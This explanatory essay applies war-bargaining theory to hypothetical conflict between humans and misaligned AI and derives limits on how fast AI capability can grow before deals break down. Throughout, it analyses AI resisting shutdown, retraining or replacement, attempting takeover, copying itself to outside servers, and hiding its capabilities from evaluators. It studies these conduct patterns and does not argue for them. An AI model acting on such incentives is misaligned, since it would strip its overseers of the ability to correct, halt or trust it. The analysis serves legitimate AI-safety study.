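# Controlling the pace of AI capability growth to keep deals between humans and AI self-enforcing

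## Why would a growing AI be unable to keep its promises?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties with opposed interests divide something they both want. Political scientists have long used it to explain wars. Over the past few years, some philosophers and AI researchers have applied it to a hypothetical conflict between humans and AI systems capable enough to resist human control. They worry about misaligned AI, meaning a system whose goals conflict with those of its developers or users. Developers might try to strike a deal with such a system. For example, it would work honestly and accept oversight, and they would keep it running or set aside some resources for its goals. But AI systems keep getting more capable, and a party that expects to be much stronger next year has a hard time making a credible promise today.

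Developers have some control over how fast AI capability grows. Deliberately slowing it (pacing) might help deals between humans and AI hold up. Whether this could work depends on why deals between rivals fail, which political scientists can explain fairly precisely.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys things, and both sides know this before they start. They could have agreed beforehand on whatever division they end up with after the fighting, and kept what the fighting destroyed.

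Suppose the AI side would win an open conflict with the human side with probability p = 0.3 (from here on, "power" means p), and that conflict would destroy a share d = 0.2 of everything at stake, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the AI side and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the human side. The AI side does better with any peaceful share above 0.24, and the human side does better with any deal that gives the AI side less than 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. Both sides therefore prefer a deal that gives the AI side between 0.24 and 0.44, which theorists call the bargaining range. The width of this range, 0.20, equals the share that fighting would destroy.

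| AI side's share | Human side's share | AI side prefers (conflict = 0.24) | Human side prefers (conflict = 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 | conflict | deal |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | deal | deal |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | deal | deal |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | conflict would be worse, so deal | conflict |

The width of the range is exactly d, and p determines only its position. At p = 0.8, the range runs from 0.64 to 0.84. Fearon needs a few mild assumptions for this, chiefly that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can split what they are fighting over.

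A deal inside the range can avoid conflict and still be bad for humans. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, stresses that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans that may be less than they had before AI existed. At p = 0.8, humans keep between 0.16 and 0.36.

### Two ways for a deal to fail

Fearon's first explanation for war is private information. Suppose the human side puts p at 0.3, while the AI side, knowing something about itself that the humans do not, puts it at 0.6. The AI side will hold out for at least 0.48 and the human side will concede at most 0.44, so no deal is acceptable to both. The AI side cannot easily fix this by explaining what it knows, because a party that gains from looking strong will claim strength whether it has it or not, and the other side therefore has little reason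 to believe it. Fearon showed this in a simple game in which one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Letting the other state announce its resolve beforehand did not change the risk of war when the announcement carried no penalty.

His second explanation is the commitment problem, which arises when a deal better for both sides exists but both know that one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen even if neither side hides anything from the other. With the same numbers, suppose the stakes are spread evenly over ten periods and both sides know that p will jump from 0.3 to 0.8 after the first period and stay there. If the human side fights at once, it can expect 0.56 per period, or 5.6 in all. If it waits, the AI side will be able to expect 0.64 per period from fighting and won't settle for less, which leaves the human side at most 0.36. Even if the AI side hands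 over everything in the first period, peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24 to the humans, so they fight. A steady split of 0.65 to the humans and 0.35 to the AI side would have been better for both, giving the humans 6.5 instead of 5.6 and the AI side 3.5 instead of 2.4. The AI side would gladly agree to that split in the first period, but the humans can't rely on it because the AI side would have no reason to honour it once p rose.

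Whether a jump in AI capability breaks the deal depends on the size of the jump and on how much conflict would destroy. In this example, a smaller jump would have left peace intact. The humans in the example also don't fear a later attack. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept when it bargains from weakness with a stronger rival. This can happen even if the state doesn't think its rival is malicious, and even if both sides understand each other perfectly and hate the costs of fighting.

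Fearon's historical case is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans in exchange for being left alone, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He claims only that this logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it produced the First World War by itself. The preventive motive is probably best seen as making other causes of war more dangerous.

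*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that commitment problems deserve attention in their own right. Missing information cannot explain every war, because learning the truth about an adversary sometimes makes war more likely. Britain spent the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted, and as it became surer, it also became more willing to fight, because it learned that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. Better measurement of AI capability might therefore help with Fearon's information problem but not with his commitment problem. It could even bring conflict forward by showing humans how fast AI capability is growing.

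Fearon allowed for a third cause, disputes over things that nobody can split, though he doubted that it mattered much in practice. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, lists such disputes among the factors that could promote conflict between humans and AI agents, and control of an off-switch looks like a good example. Powell showed that these disputes are also a commitment problem. The two sides could always draw lots for the prize, at the odds they would have had in a fight, and avoid the damage of fighting, but they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

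### Goldstein's application to AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied this model to humans and AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI & Society*, published online July 2025). (He mistakenly gives the upper end of the bargaining range as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the other side's payoff from war. It should be one minus that.) He thinks both of Fearon's problems are unusually likely here and gives three reasons to expect power to keep shifting towards AI.

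The best-supported reason to expect AI capabilities to grow is the scaling law: a language model's error falls along a predictable curve as developers add data and computing power. This pattern has held across many orders of magnitude, and developers have a financial incentive to keep adding both. Another reason is that some abilities seem to arrive suddenly. Goldstein cites work from 2022 in which models failed at certain tasks until training passed some scale, then began to succeed. The last reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each gain speeds up the next. Goldstein regards sudden and fast shifts as the most dangerous because they leave the declining side little time to find allies or reach an accommodation.

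None of this is direct evidence about p. A scaling law predicts error on a training objective, and Goldstein says in his discussion of information failures that there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of victory. More capable AI would plausibly do better in a conflict, but nobody knows how much better, and the whole argument depends on the size of that improvement.

As in the ten-period example, these shifts block deals because humans cannot trust an AI side to keep terms it accepted while weak. Goldstein adds that the rising side can see this too, and may strike first if it expects a preventive attack. He also describes deals that would themselves change p. If the dispute is about whether AI systems may improve themselves, any compromise that allows a little self-improvement also gives the AI side a little power, which it can use to reopen the compromise. An agreement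 to accept an off-switch creates the same difficulty by shifting power to humans. Fearon had seen this problem in disputes over strategic territory. The Finns refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939, partly because they expected him to use the advantage to demand more.

Goldstein briefly suggests that developers might address power shifts by limiting the rate at which AI capability grows, and by restricting how far AI systems can work on AI systems so as to rule out recursive self-improvement. He does not say how slow growth would have to be. Elsewhere in the article he writes of capping increases in capability, which is a different policy, because a cap stops the shift at some level while a limit on the rate may allow the same total shift over a longer time. It is not obvious that the side losing power should find a slower shift much more reassuring.

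He also limits his argument to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He thinks much weaker systems pose little risk, though this leaves open whether a weak misaligned AI would have reason to take a deal. Much stronger systems would fall outside the model, because they would have no more need to consider us strategically than a person stepping on an anthill has to consider the ants. The arithmetic supports this. With p = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the bargaining range still exists, but it leaves the human side between 1 and 2 per cent of what is at stake. So if pacing helps deals at all, it must do so between these extremes, while both sides could still hurt each other.

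### What counts as conflict, and who is fighting

On the human side, conflict could mean shutting a model down, retraining it to change its goals, or rolling it back to an earlier version. On the AI side, it means resisting those steps or attempting a takeover, which is an attempt to gain lasting control against human wishes. Much of this does not resemble war, and Mohseni's version is milder still. He treats disagreement as whatever happens when the two sides stop cooperating, and in his two-period model the humans' drastic move is to halt the transition to more capable AI. Halting can still leave both sides worse off, and a credible promise from the AI would avoid that loss.

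Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the harsher version. An AI system earns a steady reward while it runs, faces a fixed chance of shutdown at every step, and may at any point give up some reward, once, to take control for good. If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step and the system values a reward one step ahead at 99 per cent of a reward now, staying under human control is worth about 50 steps' reward, and takeover is worth 99 minus the reward given up. The system therefore does better by taking over unless it must give up about 49 steps' reward or more. Saklakov concludes that if the AI loses nothing by trying, no peace is stable, because humans who see the attempt coming will shut the system down first. But he assumes that takeover always succeeds, which fixes p at 1. He also leaves deals out of the model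 by giving the two sides nothing to offer each other, so it is not surprising that none survives.

The two sides will probably also lose quite different amounts in a conflict. A developer with a slightly older model available loses little by rolling back, while the newer model loses everything it was trying to do. In Fearon's theory of war, each state has its own losses from fighting, and the range of deals both prefer to war is as wide as the two sides' losses combined. The less a developer loses by rolling back, the fewer deals it will accept, which narrows the range.

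Developers usually gain capability by training a new model, so the model that makes a promise is often not the one that becomes strong enough to break it. If its successor shares its goals, the successive models behave like a rising state. If not, the present model is a declining party, about to be replaced by one with other aims, which gives it its own reason to act early. Goldstein argues that the structure of the game matters more than whether the AI side is a single powerful agent, a swarm of copies, or a union of different systems, but that conclusion seems hasty for promises.

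The human side is no more unified. A developer can switch off its own model but cannot bind a rival company or a government, and most of the people who would lose from a takeover have no say in the deal. Mohseni argues that only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage. The simplest reading of the arithmetic treats the AI side as one line of models with similar goals, and the human side as its developer plus the authorities that would back the developer up. When Mohseni says an AI "prefers" something, he is summarizing what the systems reliably do and makes no claim about their inner states.

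### Who controls the growth

Fearon's model of preventive war takes the rise in p as given. Powell suggests differences in economic growth or in social and political development as possible causes, neither of which the declining state controls. It can fight now or accept worse terms later. Fearon notes that the rising state may have a reason to limit its own growth, or to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because doing so may save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some as well, in this way. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* similarly suggests that a rising country could commit not to become much more powerful, or to compensate the other side for its weaker position. But the rising state must also be able to keep a promise not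 to grow.

Humans stand to lose power as AI grows more capable, but they have some control over that growth. An AI developer decides when to start the next training run, how large to make it, and whether to release the result, whereas the German general staff could not slow down Russia's railways. To the extent that humans control the growth, they can keep it slow themselves and do not need the AI to promise it. Their control is only partial, because rival developers are training their own models, and AI systems that improved other AI systems would leave humans with less of the choice.

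## How large can one gain in power be before a deal breaks down?

Developers who can choose how fast AI gains power would want to know how large an increase a deal can survive. Robert Powell worked this out for rivals in general, and his answer depends mostly on how much a conflict would destroy.

### Deriving the limit

Suppose the human side and the AI side divide a flow of benefits worth 1 per period. Each period is one generation of AI, meaning one model release or major training step. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. With δ = 0.95, the whole flow from now on is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 20. The AI side's power is p now and p′ after the next generation. Either side can start a conflict in any period, and the winner then takes the whole flow permanently, less the share d that the fighting destroys.

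If the human side fights now, it can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

With p = 0.10 and d = 0.2, this comes to 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 14.4.

The AI side would rather buy the humans off, since it is weak now and will be stronger later. It can let them have all of today's flow, which is worth 1. It can also promise them part of every later flow, but they will believe only some of that. From the next period on, the AI side can expect p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ) from fighting, so it would break any promise that left it with less. The most the humans can count on from peace is therefore today's flow plus, discounted by δ, everything the AI side won't be able to claim tomorrow:

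1 + δ[1 − p′(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

They fight if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives the condition under which no peaceful deal is possible:

δp′ − p > d/(1 − d).

Suppose d = 0.2 again, and the next generation raises the AI side's power from 0.10 to 0.30. The AI side could then claim 4.8 by fighting, so peace can give the humans up to 1 + 0.95 × 15.2 = 15.44. This is more than the 14.4 they would get by fighting now, so a deal is possible. If power rises to 0.50 instead, the AI side could claim 8, peace is worth at most 12.4 to the humans, and they do better by fighting now. A deal is no longer possible once the AI side's power would rise above about 0.37. If conflict would destroy only 5 per cent of what is at stake (d = 0.05), fighting now is worth 17.1 to the humans, and that limit falls to about 0.16.

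| Share that conflict destroys (d) | No deal if AI power next period exceeds | Largest gain a deal can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.116 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.061 |
| 0.10 | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| 0.20 | 0.368 | 0.268 |
| 0.40 | 0.807 | 0.707 |
| 0.50 | no such level | any |

All rows use p = 0.10 and δ = 0.95. If d is above about 0.46, the humans would not prefer to fight even if the AI's next gain in power made its victory certain.

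The starting level of power matters much less than d. From p = 0.50, with d = 0.2, the largest tolerable gain is 0.29 instead of 0.27. Delay also does little for the deal unless it makes the step smaller or the humans use the time to make themselves harder to defeat. If developers wait twice as long before releasing the same model, δ falls to about 0.90, because the humans collect more of the flow in the meantime, and the break point moves only from 0.37 to 0.39.

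Powell's 2006 article gives the same result in a different form. If power rises by Δ and both sides are very patient, the declining side fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. The gain is multiplied by (1 − d) because fighting damages the prize that the rising side becomes more likely to win. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) gives each side its own loss from fighting, and the limit for patient parties is the sum of the two losses. If the human side would lose 0.03 of the flow in a conflict and the AI side 0.07, a gain of more than about 0.10 breaks the deal. This version suits AI better, since a developer would probably lose less from a conflict than its model would.

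### Two claims on one pie

Powell proved a result that applies beyond war. Bargaining must fail if what one side can secure alone, meaning the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other side does, rises in one period by more than the bargaining surplus. That surplus is everything there is to divide minus the total the two sides can secure alone today. In the example, the whole flow is worth 20 and the two sides can secure 14.4 and 1.6, so the surplus is 4.

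The deal breaks down because the two sides' claims add up to more than the total. When power is about to reach 0.50, the humans can secure 14.4 by acting now. The AI side will be able to secure 8 next period, which is worth 7.6 today. Together they have claims on 22 out of a total of 20. Any peaceful path would leave one side with less than it could get by fighting, so that side would fight. If power never changes, the claims can't exceed the total, so this kind of failure can't happen.

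The same problem appears in politics with no armies involved. Powell discusses a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a poor majority governs and a rich elite considers a coup. The elite has less to lose from a coup during a recession. The poor would promise years of low taxes to prevent a coup, but they can't cut this year's taxes below zero, and they would raise taxes again once the economy recovered and the threat faded. The rich know this, so they launch the coup during the recession.

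A first-strike advantage can also break a deal. Suppose each side is more likely to win if it attacks first, so that the AI side wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if the humans do. A side that keeps negotiating gives up the first strike, which in effect gives the other side a gain of 2f. Powell shows that patient parties will fight if 2f(1 − d) > d, which for d = 0.2 means f greater than 0.125. This effect adds to that of growth in power. If f is 0.05, the first-strike advantage uses up 0.10 of the 0.25 gain that patient parties could otherwise tolerate, leaving 0.15 for growth. A developer worried about surprise moves by its model, such as copying itself to outside servers before anyone can shut it down, should therefore allow smaller steps than the basic formula suggests.

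The size of a gain in power also matters when two sides bargain over a source of power, such as Finland's islands in 1939. Fearon found in a 1996 manuscript that concessions in these disputes don't lead to war as long as small ones shift power only a little, because the declining side never has enough reason to fight and keeps giving ground. Fighting starts when one concession shifts power a lot at once, as when a side gives up a mountain pass it needs to defend the territory behind it. Letting an AI system run without anyone able to interrupt it might be a concession of that kind.

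### Who keeps what peace saves

The break points in the table are the most favourable ones for peace. They rest on the assumption that, after the AI side has become stronger, the humans still get everything except what the AI side could win by fighting. This is natural if the humans make the offers. If the AI side makes them, it can push the humans down to what they would get from fighting and keep all the savings from peace.

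Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* analyzes a game in which the rising side makes every offer. The most that side can credibly give is all of today's flow plus whatever the other side could win by fighting tomorrow. In the example with d = 0.2, this means the humans prefer to fight now if AI power will exceed about 0.118, instead of 0.37. With d = 0.05 the break point is 0.108, so gains of one or two percentage points are enough to break the deal. Powell's 2006 article similarly finds that, in bargaining over territory, a jump in power of any size can lead to war if the dissatisfied side holds all the bargaining power and both sides are patient enough.

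So a step below Powell's limit does not guarantee peace. His condition shows when a deal is impossible, but the actual limit lies somewhere between the two break points, depending on how the sides split the savings. The AI side may well get most of the savings. Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that an AI's bargaining power (advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself) rises with its capability. This seems reasonable, and it would push the limit towards the lower break point over time. Slowing growth would then have to be combined with some arrangement under which humans set the terms.

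### A rule for developers

Powell's condition suggests that no generation should raise the AI side's chance of winning a conflict by more than the share of the stakes that the conflict would destroy. If conflict would destroy a tenth of what is at stake (d = 0.1), no single release should raise that chance by more than ten percentage points. This rule is slightly stricter than the condition requires, since the exact limit in this case is about 12 percentage points.

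Under this rule, developers would not need to know p very accurately, only how much a new generation changes it. But they would need a good estimate of d, because an error there is dangerous. A developer who thinks d is 0.2 would consider a gain of 0.15 safe. If d is really 0.05, that gain is more than twice what a deal could survive.

It is also unclear how often real shifts in power come near such a limit. Powell doubted that they cause many wars this way. In his 1999 book, he judged shifts from unequal economic growth too small to do so, though he admitted that plausible numbers for such simple models are very hard to find. He added in a later essay that a side facing a shock can usually offset part of it by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics. Rui de Figueiredo found that politically weak fiscal conservatives, who did not expect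 to hold the legislature for long, were more likely to back a line-item veto for the governor, which makes it harder for successors to change their policies. Power in a legislature can shift quickly because control may depend on a single seat.

AI might resemble either case. If a more capable model is only a somewhat better opponent, each gain in power could be small compared with the damage from conflict, and the rule would rarely matter. If some ability works like the deciding seat, one ordinary-looking release could exceed the limit. We don't yet have a good basis for saying which is more likely.

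### What the rule takes for granted

Both sides have to know p and d. Powell deliberately left out hidden information, but a rule that responds to capability gives AI systems a reason to hide it. In Mohseni's model, humans would halt a highly capable AI if they recognized it, and such AIs are not too common. If hiding is easy enough, all highly capable AIs hide their ability, including those aligned with humans, because an aligned AI also loses if humans halt it. Looking weak is then no evidence of bad intentions, and evaluators learn nothing about capability either.

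The derivation also assumes that the AI side can give the humans no more than today's flow. Powell compares this limit to a shortage of cash and notes that outside help, such as loans or foreign aid, can ease it. AI may be able to exceed the limit by doing unusually valuable work right away. If it produced a one-time benefit worth two extra periods of the whole flow, and the humans could keep it only by keeping the peace, the break point at d = 0.2 would rise from 0.37 to 0.50. But this works only if the AI is already capable enough to produce something that valuable, and a weak system with p = 0.10 might not be. Humans also already hold nearly all of today's flow, so letting them keep it offers them little more than they have.

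The analysis so far also assumes that each party is unified. Powell shows that a government may fight because winning would help it stay in office, even when the country as a whole would do better with a deal. The same could happen on the AI side. In the earlier case of p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the bargaining range was 0.24 to 0.44. Suppose the current model expects a 50 per cent chance that developers will replace it with a successor whose goals it doesn't share, and that winning a conflict would remove this danger. A deal is then worth only half as much to the current model, so it needs a share of at least 0.48. That is above the upper limit of 0.44, so no bargain is possible. Because AI power hasn't changed, no pacing rule for p would catch the problem.

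Powell's basic model treats defence as free, but real oversight uses resources. When Powell changes the model so that both sides must spend resources every period to deter attack, at least one side prefers war if deterrence takes a larger share than fighting would destroy, even with no shift in power. He cites Eisenhower, who wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If monitoring AI systems took up 6 per cent of the flow in every period and a conflict would destroy 5 per cent, slowing capability growth would not remove the incentive to fight, though monitoring that used less of the flow might.

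The assumption that fits AI worst is probably that humans must either deal or fight. They might also halt capability growth, as in Mohseni's two-period model, where humans can halt to keep their current terms, and do so whenever the later agreement would give them less. They therefore tolerate much smaller gains in AI power than Powell's declining state, which accepts worse terms because fighting would be worse still. With d = 0.2, a rise in AI power from 0.10 to 0.30 cuts the best share the humans can count on from 0.92 to 0.76. Powell's humans would accept that, but humans who could halt without loss would not unless the more capable AI enlarged the whole flow by at least 21 per cent, enough to make up for their smaller share.

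## Does it help to spread the same growth over many small steps?

Powell's one-step condition limits how much power an AI side can gain from one generation to the next. Developers could stay under that limit by splitting a large gain across many small releases. Splitting the gain helps very little unless it also makes the growth take years longer.

Many scholars of rising powers have treated slow shifts in power as manageable because the declining state can concede a little at a time and never reaches a point where war is worthwhile. Goldstein's worry about sudden jumps in AI power rests partly on this view, for which he cites Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). His examples of dangerous jumps, which he takes from the political scientist Jack Levy, include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and Iraq's nuclear programme.

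In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) let power shift over any number of periods, with neither side hiding anything, and found a condition for war that covers more cases than earlier work had. Even a fairly slow shift can cause a preventive war if it persists, though the war may come only after some delay.

### Adding up the steps

The reasoning is a short extension of Powell's. The humans are deciding at date t whether to fight, and they look k periods ahead instead of one. The AI side could let them have everything until then, but from that date on it can claim p(t+k)(1 − d)/(1 − δ). The most that humans can count on from peace is therefore the whole flow minus that future claim, discounted over k periods:

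[1 − δ^k · p(t+k)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

Fighting now is worth (1 − p(t))(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to them, as before. Peace has to be worth at least as much, which simplifies to

δ^k · p(t+k) − p(t) ≤ d/(1 − d).

This inequality must hold for every date t and every k. Powell's condition is the case k = 1. If the inequality holds for all pairs of dates and AI power never falls, the flow can always be split so that neither side would rather fight. If it fails for even one pair, conflict eventually occurs.

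The numbers from here on are simple arithmetic on this model, using values of d and δ picked for illustration, not estimated. Krainin and Powell are not responsible for them.

Suppose d = 0.2, which makes the right-hand side 0.25, and a payoff loses about 5 per cent of its value for each year of delay. A developer makes ten releases within one year, and each raises the AI side's power by 5 percentage points, taking it from 0.10 to 0.60. The left-hand side is about 0.05 for any single release, far below the limit, but it is 0.95 × 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.47 for the whole year. Humans could expect an average of 0.72 of the flow from then on if they fought at the start of the year, and at most 0.54 under peace, so they fight. The first six releases alone would be enough to make them fight.

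Splitting the same year's growth into a hundred releases instead of ten would not help keep deals self-enforcing. Humans who are thinking clearly compare fighting now with the whole future they expect, even if each small release seems harmless next to the one before it.

Small steps could keep the peace if humans looked only one release ahead. At each release, they would weigh fighting against a loss of 5 points and accept the loss. After the tenth release, fighting would be worth 0.32 to them instead of 0.72, though they would never have thought it worthwhile to fight. This peace would depend on humans making the mistake of not looking further ahead, and developers who planned on that mistake would be exploiting the people the deal is meant to protect.

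Fearon's finding about small concessions may not conflict with Krainin's. Fearon considered disputes in which power shifts only when the declining side gives something up, so the transfer can be made slowly enough to keep the peace. Krainin's result concerns a shift that will happen whether or not the declining side concedes anything.

### A speed limit

If the same 50 points are spread evenly over 20 years, the left-hand side of the condition, seen from the start, rises to about 0.12 after 16 years and then falls slightly. It stays well below 0.25, so a deal can last. The AI side ends up as strong as in the one-year case, but so much later that humans would rather enjoy the years in between than destroy a fifth of everything now.

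The shortest time in which power could go from 0.10 to 0.60 is about 10.8 years. This is the time it takes for 0.60, discounted at 5 per cent a year, to fall to 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, where the two sides of the condition are equal: ln(0.60/0.35)/0.05 ≈ 10.8.

For steady growth from zero, the model gives a simple formula. Let r be the yearly discount rate, here 0.05, and let power grow by m each year, so that p = m·t after t years. Its discounted value is e^(−rt)·m·t, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. This rises at first, because the AI side is getting stronger, and falls later, because that strength is so far away. It peaks at t = 1/r, which is 20 years here, at a value of m/(e·r). Peace needs this peak to stay at or below d/(1 − d), so

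m ≤ e · r · d/(1 − d).

With d = 0.2 and r = 0.05, the AI side's chance of winning can rise by at most about 3.4 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would take about 29 years to go from no chance of winning to certain victory.

| Share that conflict destroys (d) | Limit at 2% discounting | Limit at 5% | Limit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
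| 0.40 | 4.9 | 12.3 | 24.7 |

The entries are percentage points of AI power per year, for steady growth from zero. The formula is slightly too strict for d = 0.40 because it ignores the fact that p cannot exceed 1, so the table corrects for this. As with a single step, the limit depends heavily on d. If a developer could roll its model back with little loss, so that conflict destroyed only 5 per cent of the stakes, p would have to take about 140 years to rise from 0 to 1.

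How the losses are split between the two sides also matters. With one step and patient parties, only the sum of their losses counted. Over a long shift, humans count their own loss in full, since they would bear it now, while the AI side's loss only reduces the claims it can make years later. A developer that would lose less than its model therefore has to go slower. If a conflict would lose the developer 0.03 of the flow and the model 0.07, the limit is about 0.7 points a year. With those losses swapped, it is about 1.1.

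All these limits assume that humans keep everything the AI side could not win by fighting. If the AI side makes every offer instead, each year of waiting has to be worthwhile on its own, and the limit from zero drops to r · d/(1 − d), or 1.25 points a year in the main example.

### Spending the allowance once

The one-step limit does not renew with each generation. Under the cumulative condition, a developer with d = 0.2 cannot add almost 25 points, let things settle, and then add another 25. Starting from 0.10, the AI side's power could jump to 0.35 at once without breaking the deal, but after that it could grow by only 5 per cent of its own level each year, which is less than 2 points in the first year. Even on this schedule, the fastest that peace allows, it would reach 0.60 only after the same 10.8 years.

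Step size still matters a little. If developers delivered the 20-year rise as four releases of 12.5 points, five years apart, the left-hand side would reach about 0.19, against 0.12 for smooth growth. Lumpy growth uses up more of the margin, so a developer close to the limit would have reason to smooth it out, though smoothing helps much less than spreading the growth over more calendar time.

AI power might also grow by a steady percentage instead of a steady number of points, for example if each generation of AI helped to build the next. In the main example, the limit for this kind of growth is 10 per cent a year, so power may double about every seven years. The deal is closest to breaking when p is 0.25. The AI side is then about 14 years from certain victory, which is worth 0.50 today, exactly 0.25 more than p. Growth no faster than the discount rate never breaks a deal, however little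 a conflict would destroy.

This suggests that a slower shift should reassure the side that is losing power, but only because people care less about what is further off. A cap on total growth can remove the reason to fight at any speed. For example, humans would have no reason to fight if everyone knew that AI power would rise from 0.10 to 0.30 and stop there. Goldstein quotes Levy making a similar point about states, that the preventive motive is much weaker when the challenger has limited room to grow. Developers who could credibly promise a low ceiling on AI power would not need to worry much about pace.

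A pause followed by the same burst of growth barely helps by this measure. Holding power at 0.10 for a year before the ten releases would lower the figure from 0.47 to 0.44, and it would return to 0.47 when the pause ended. The figure depends on how fast humans expect power to grow over the next decade or two, which in turn depends on the choices of people who may not be running the company by then.

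### When the limit is tightest

With steady growth, the condition is hardest to meet while the AI side is weakest. The limit is 3.4 points a year from a starting power of zero, 4.2 from 0.10, 5.9 from 0.30 and 8.7 from 0.50. From 0.75 upwards there is no limit, because the AI side can gain at most 25 more points.

This is because discounting shrinks the claim the AI side already has as well as the one it is about to gain. At p = 0.50, delaying a conflict by a year lowers the present value of the existing claim by about 2.5 points, which offsets the same amount of growth. At p = 0, there is no existing claim to shrink. Humans would also be almost sure to win a conflict at that stage, so their chance to act is most valuable just as they begin to lose it.

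Humans are most tempted to call off a deal and shut the system down in the early period, while it is still weak, and a weak AI that understood this would have good reason to doubt their promises. Goldstein's view that much weaker systems pose little risk may be right about what such systems could do, but it is misleading about deals. The arithmetic therefore suggests pacing growth most strictly in this early period, even though doing so seems least necessary then.

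The limit on growth is tighter for more patient humans. If they discount at 2 per cent a year instead of 5, they can tolerate growth of only 1.4 points a year, and the limit approaches zero as the discount rate does. For perfectly patient humans, the total rise in AI power must never exceed d/(1 − d), however long it takes. Slow growth should therefore give little comfort to people who care a great deal about the far future. A firm worried about next year's revenue would tolerate much faster growth, but its tolerance isn't evidence of good judgment about the long run.

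The prospect of an alignment breakthrough, like impatience, can make the future count for less. Suppose researchers have a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a way to make AI goals reliably safe, after which the AI side would press no claims of its own. Humans should then discount the AI side's future power at 10 per cent instead of 5, and the speed limit doubles to 6.8 points a year. Mohseni argues more loosely that humans should use the period in which they still have leverage to build tools for verifying alignment and enforcing commitments. But a misaligned AI would see the same research as a threat to its future share and would want more now to make up for it.

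### Conflict after a quiet period

Krainin also found that a shift in power may cause war only after some delay. This may seem odd, because Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, modelled a declining state that is unsure how much its rival wants and concluded that, if there is going to be a war, the state prefers to fight it sooner.

Whether humans wait or fight depends on how fast they are losing power at the time. Suppose AI power starts at 0.01 and grows by 30 per cent a year, which is far too fast for lasting peace. In the first year, humans lose only about 0.3 percentage points of power by waiting, whereas fighting would destroy a fifth of everything. They do better to wait and keep the whole flow of benefits. The AI side also prefers to wait, since it is getting stronger. After a little more than five years, AI power reaches 0.05 and is growing by 1.5 percentage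 points a year. From then on, humans lose more by waiting another year than a year of peace is worth to them, so they fight.

Both sides would keep their promises for five years, even though they knew that there was never a deal that could last. An outside observer might reasonably conclude from those years that the deal was working. A developer's record of good relations with its models would therefore be weak evidence that the arrangement could survive further growth, especially if the fast growth was still to come.

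### Whether slow shifts cause wars

Krainin presents his result as a link between bargaining models and Power Transition Theory, an older school that explains major wars by long-term changes in the balance of power between leading states. The result bears on Powell's judgement that unequal economic growth shifts power too slowly to cause many wars, because a shift that looks too small to cause war in any one year might still be large enough over thirty years.

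At least one historical case supports Powell's view, though the cumulative condition would also have predicted peace in that case. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on Political Violence at a Glance, notes that Japan and Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s and that Americans never saw either as a security threat. Both countries had decided not to build powerful militaries, so their growth probably did little to change their chance of winning a war. A war between such economies would also have destroyed an enormous amount.

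Better tests are hard to run. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that researchers need to know how leaders expected the balance of power to change, which measures of power at the time do not show. Krainin's theory makes this harder, because the relevant expectations may reach decades ahead. Anyone applying the speed limit to AI faces the same problem. Powell's one-step condition requires a guess about the next model. The cumulative condition, in the main example, requires a forecast of AI power 20 years out, which nobody can make with any confidence. The cumulative condition is probably best used as a reason to distrust schedules that look safe one release at a time, not as a way to set precise limits.

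### Peace on worsening terms

Even if the AI side's power grows slowly enough to keep the peace, the terms will shift in its favor, because it can claim more as its power grows. The table follows the path on which that power rises from 0.10 to 0.60 over 20 years and then stays level.

| Year | AI power (p) | Humans' average share if they fight now | Most they can average in peace from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
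| 0 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 0.475 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Humans are worse off in each row than in the one before, but they never reach a year in which fighting would be better for them than peace. If growth continued at the speed limit until the AI side was certain to win, humans would get at most a fifth of the flow, which is what the AI side would save by not fighting, and they might get nothing.

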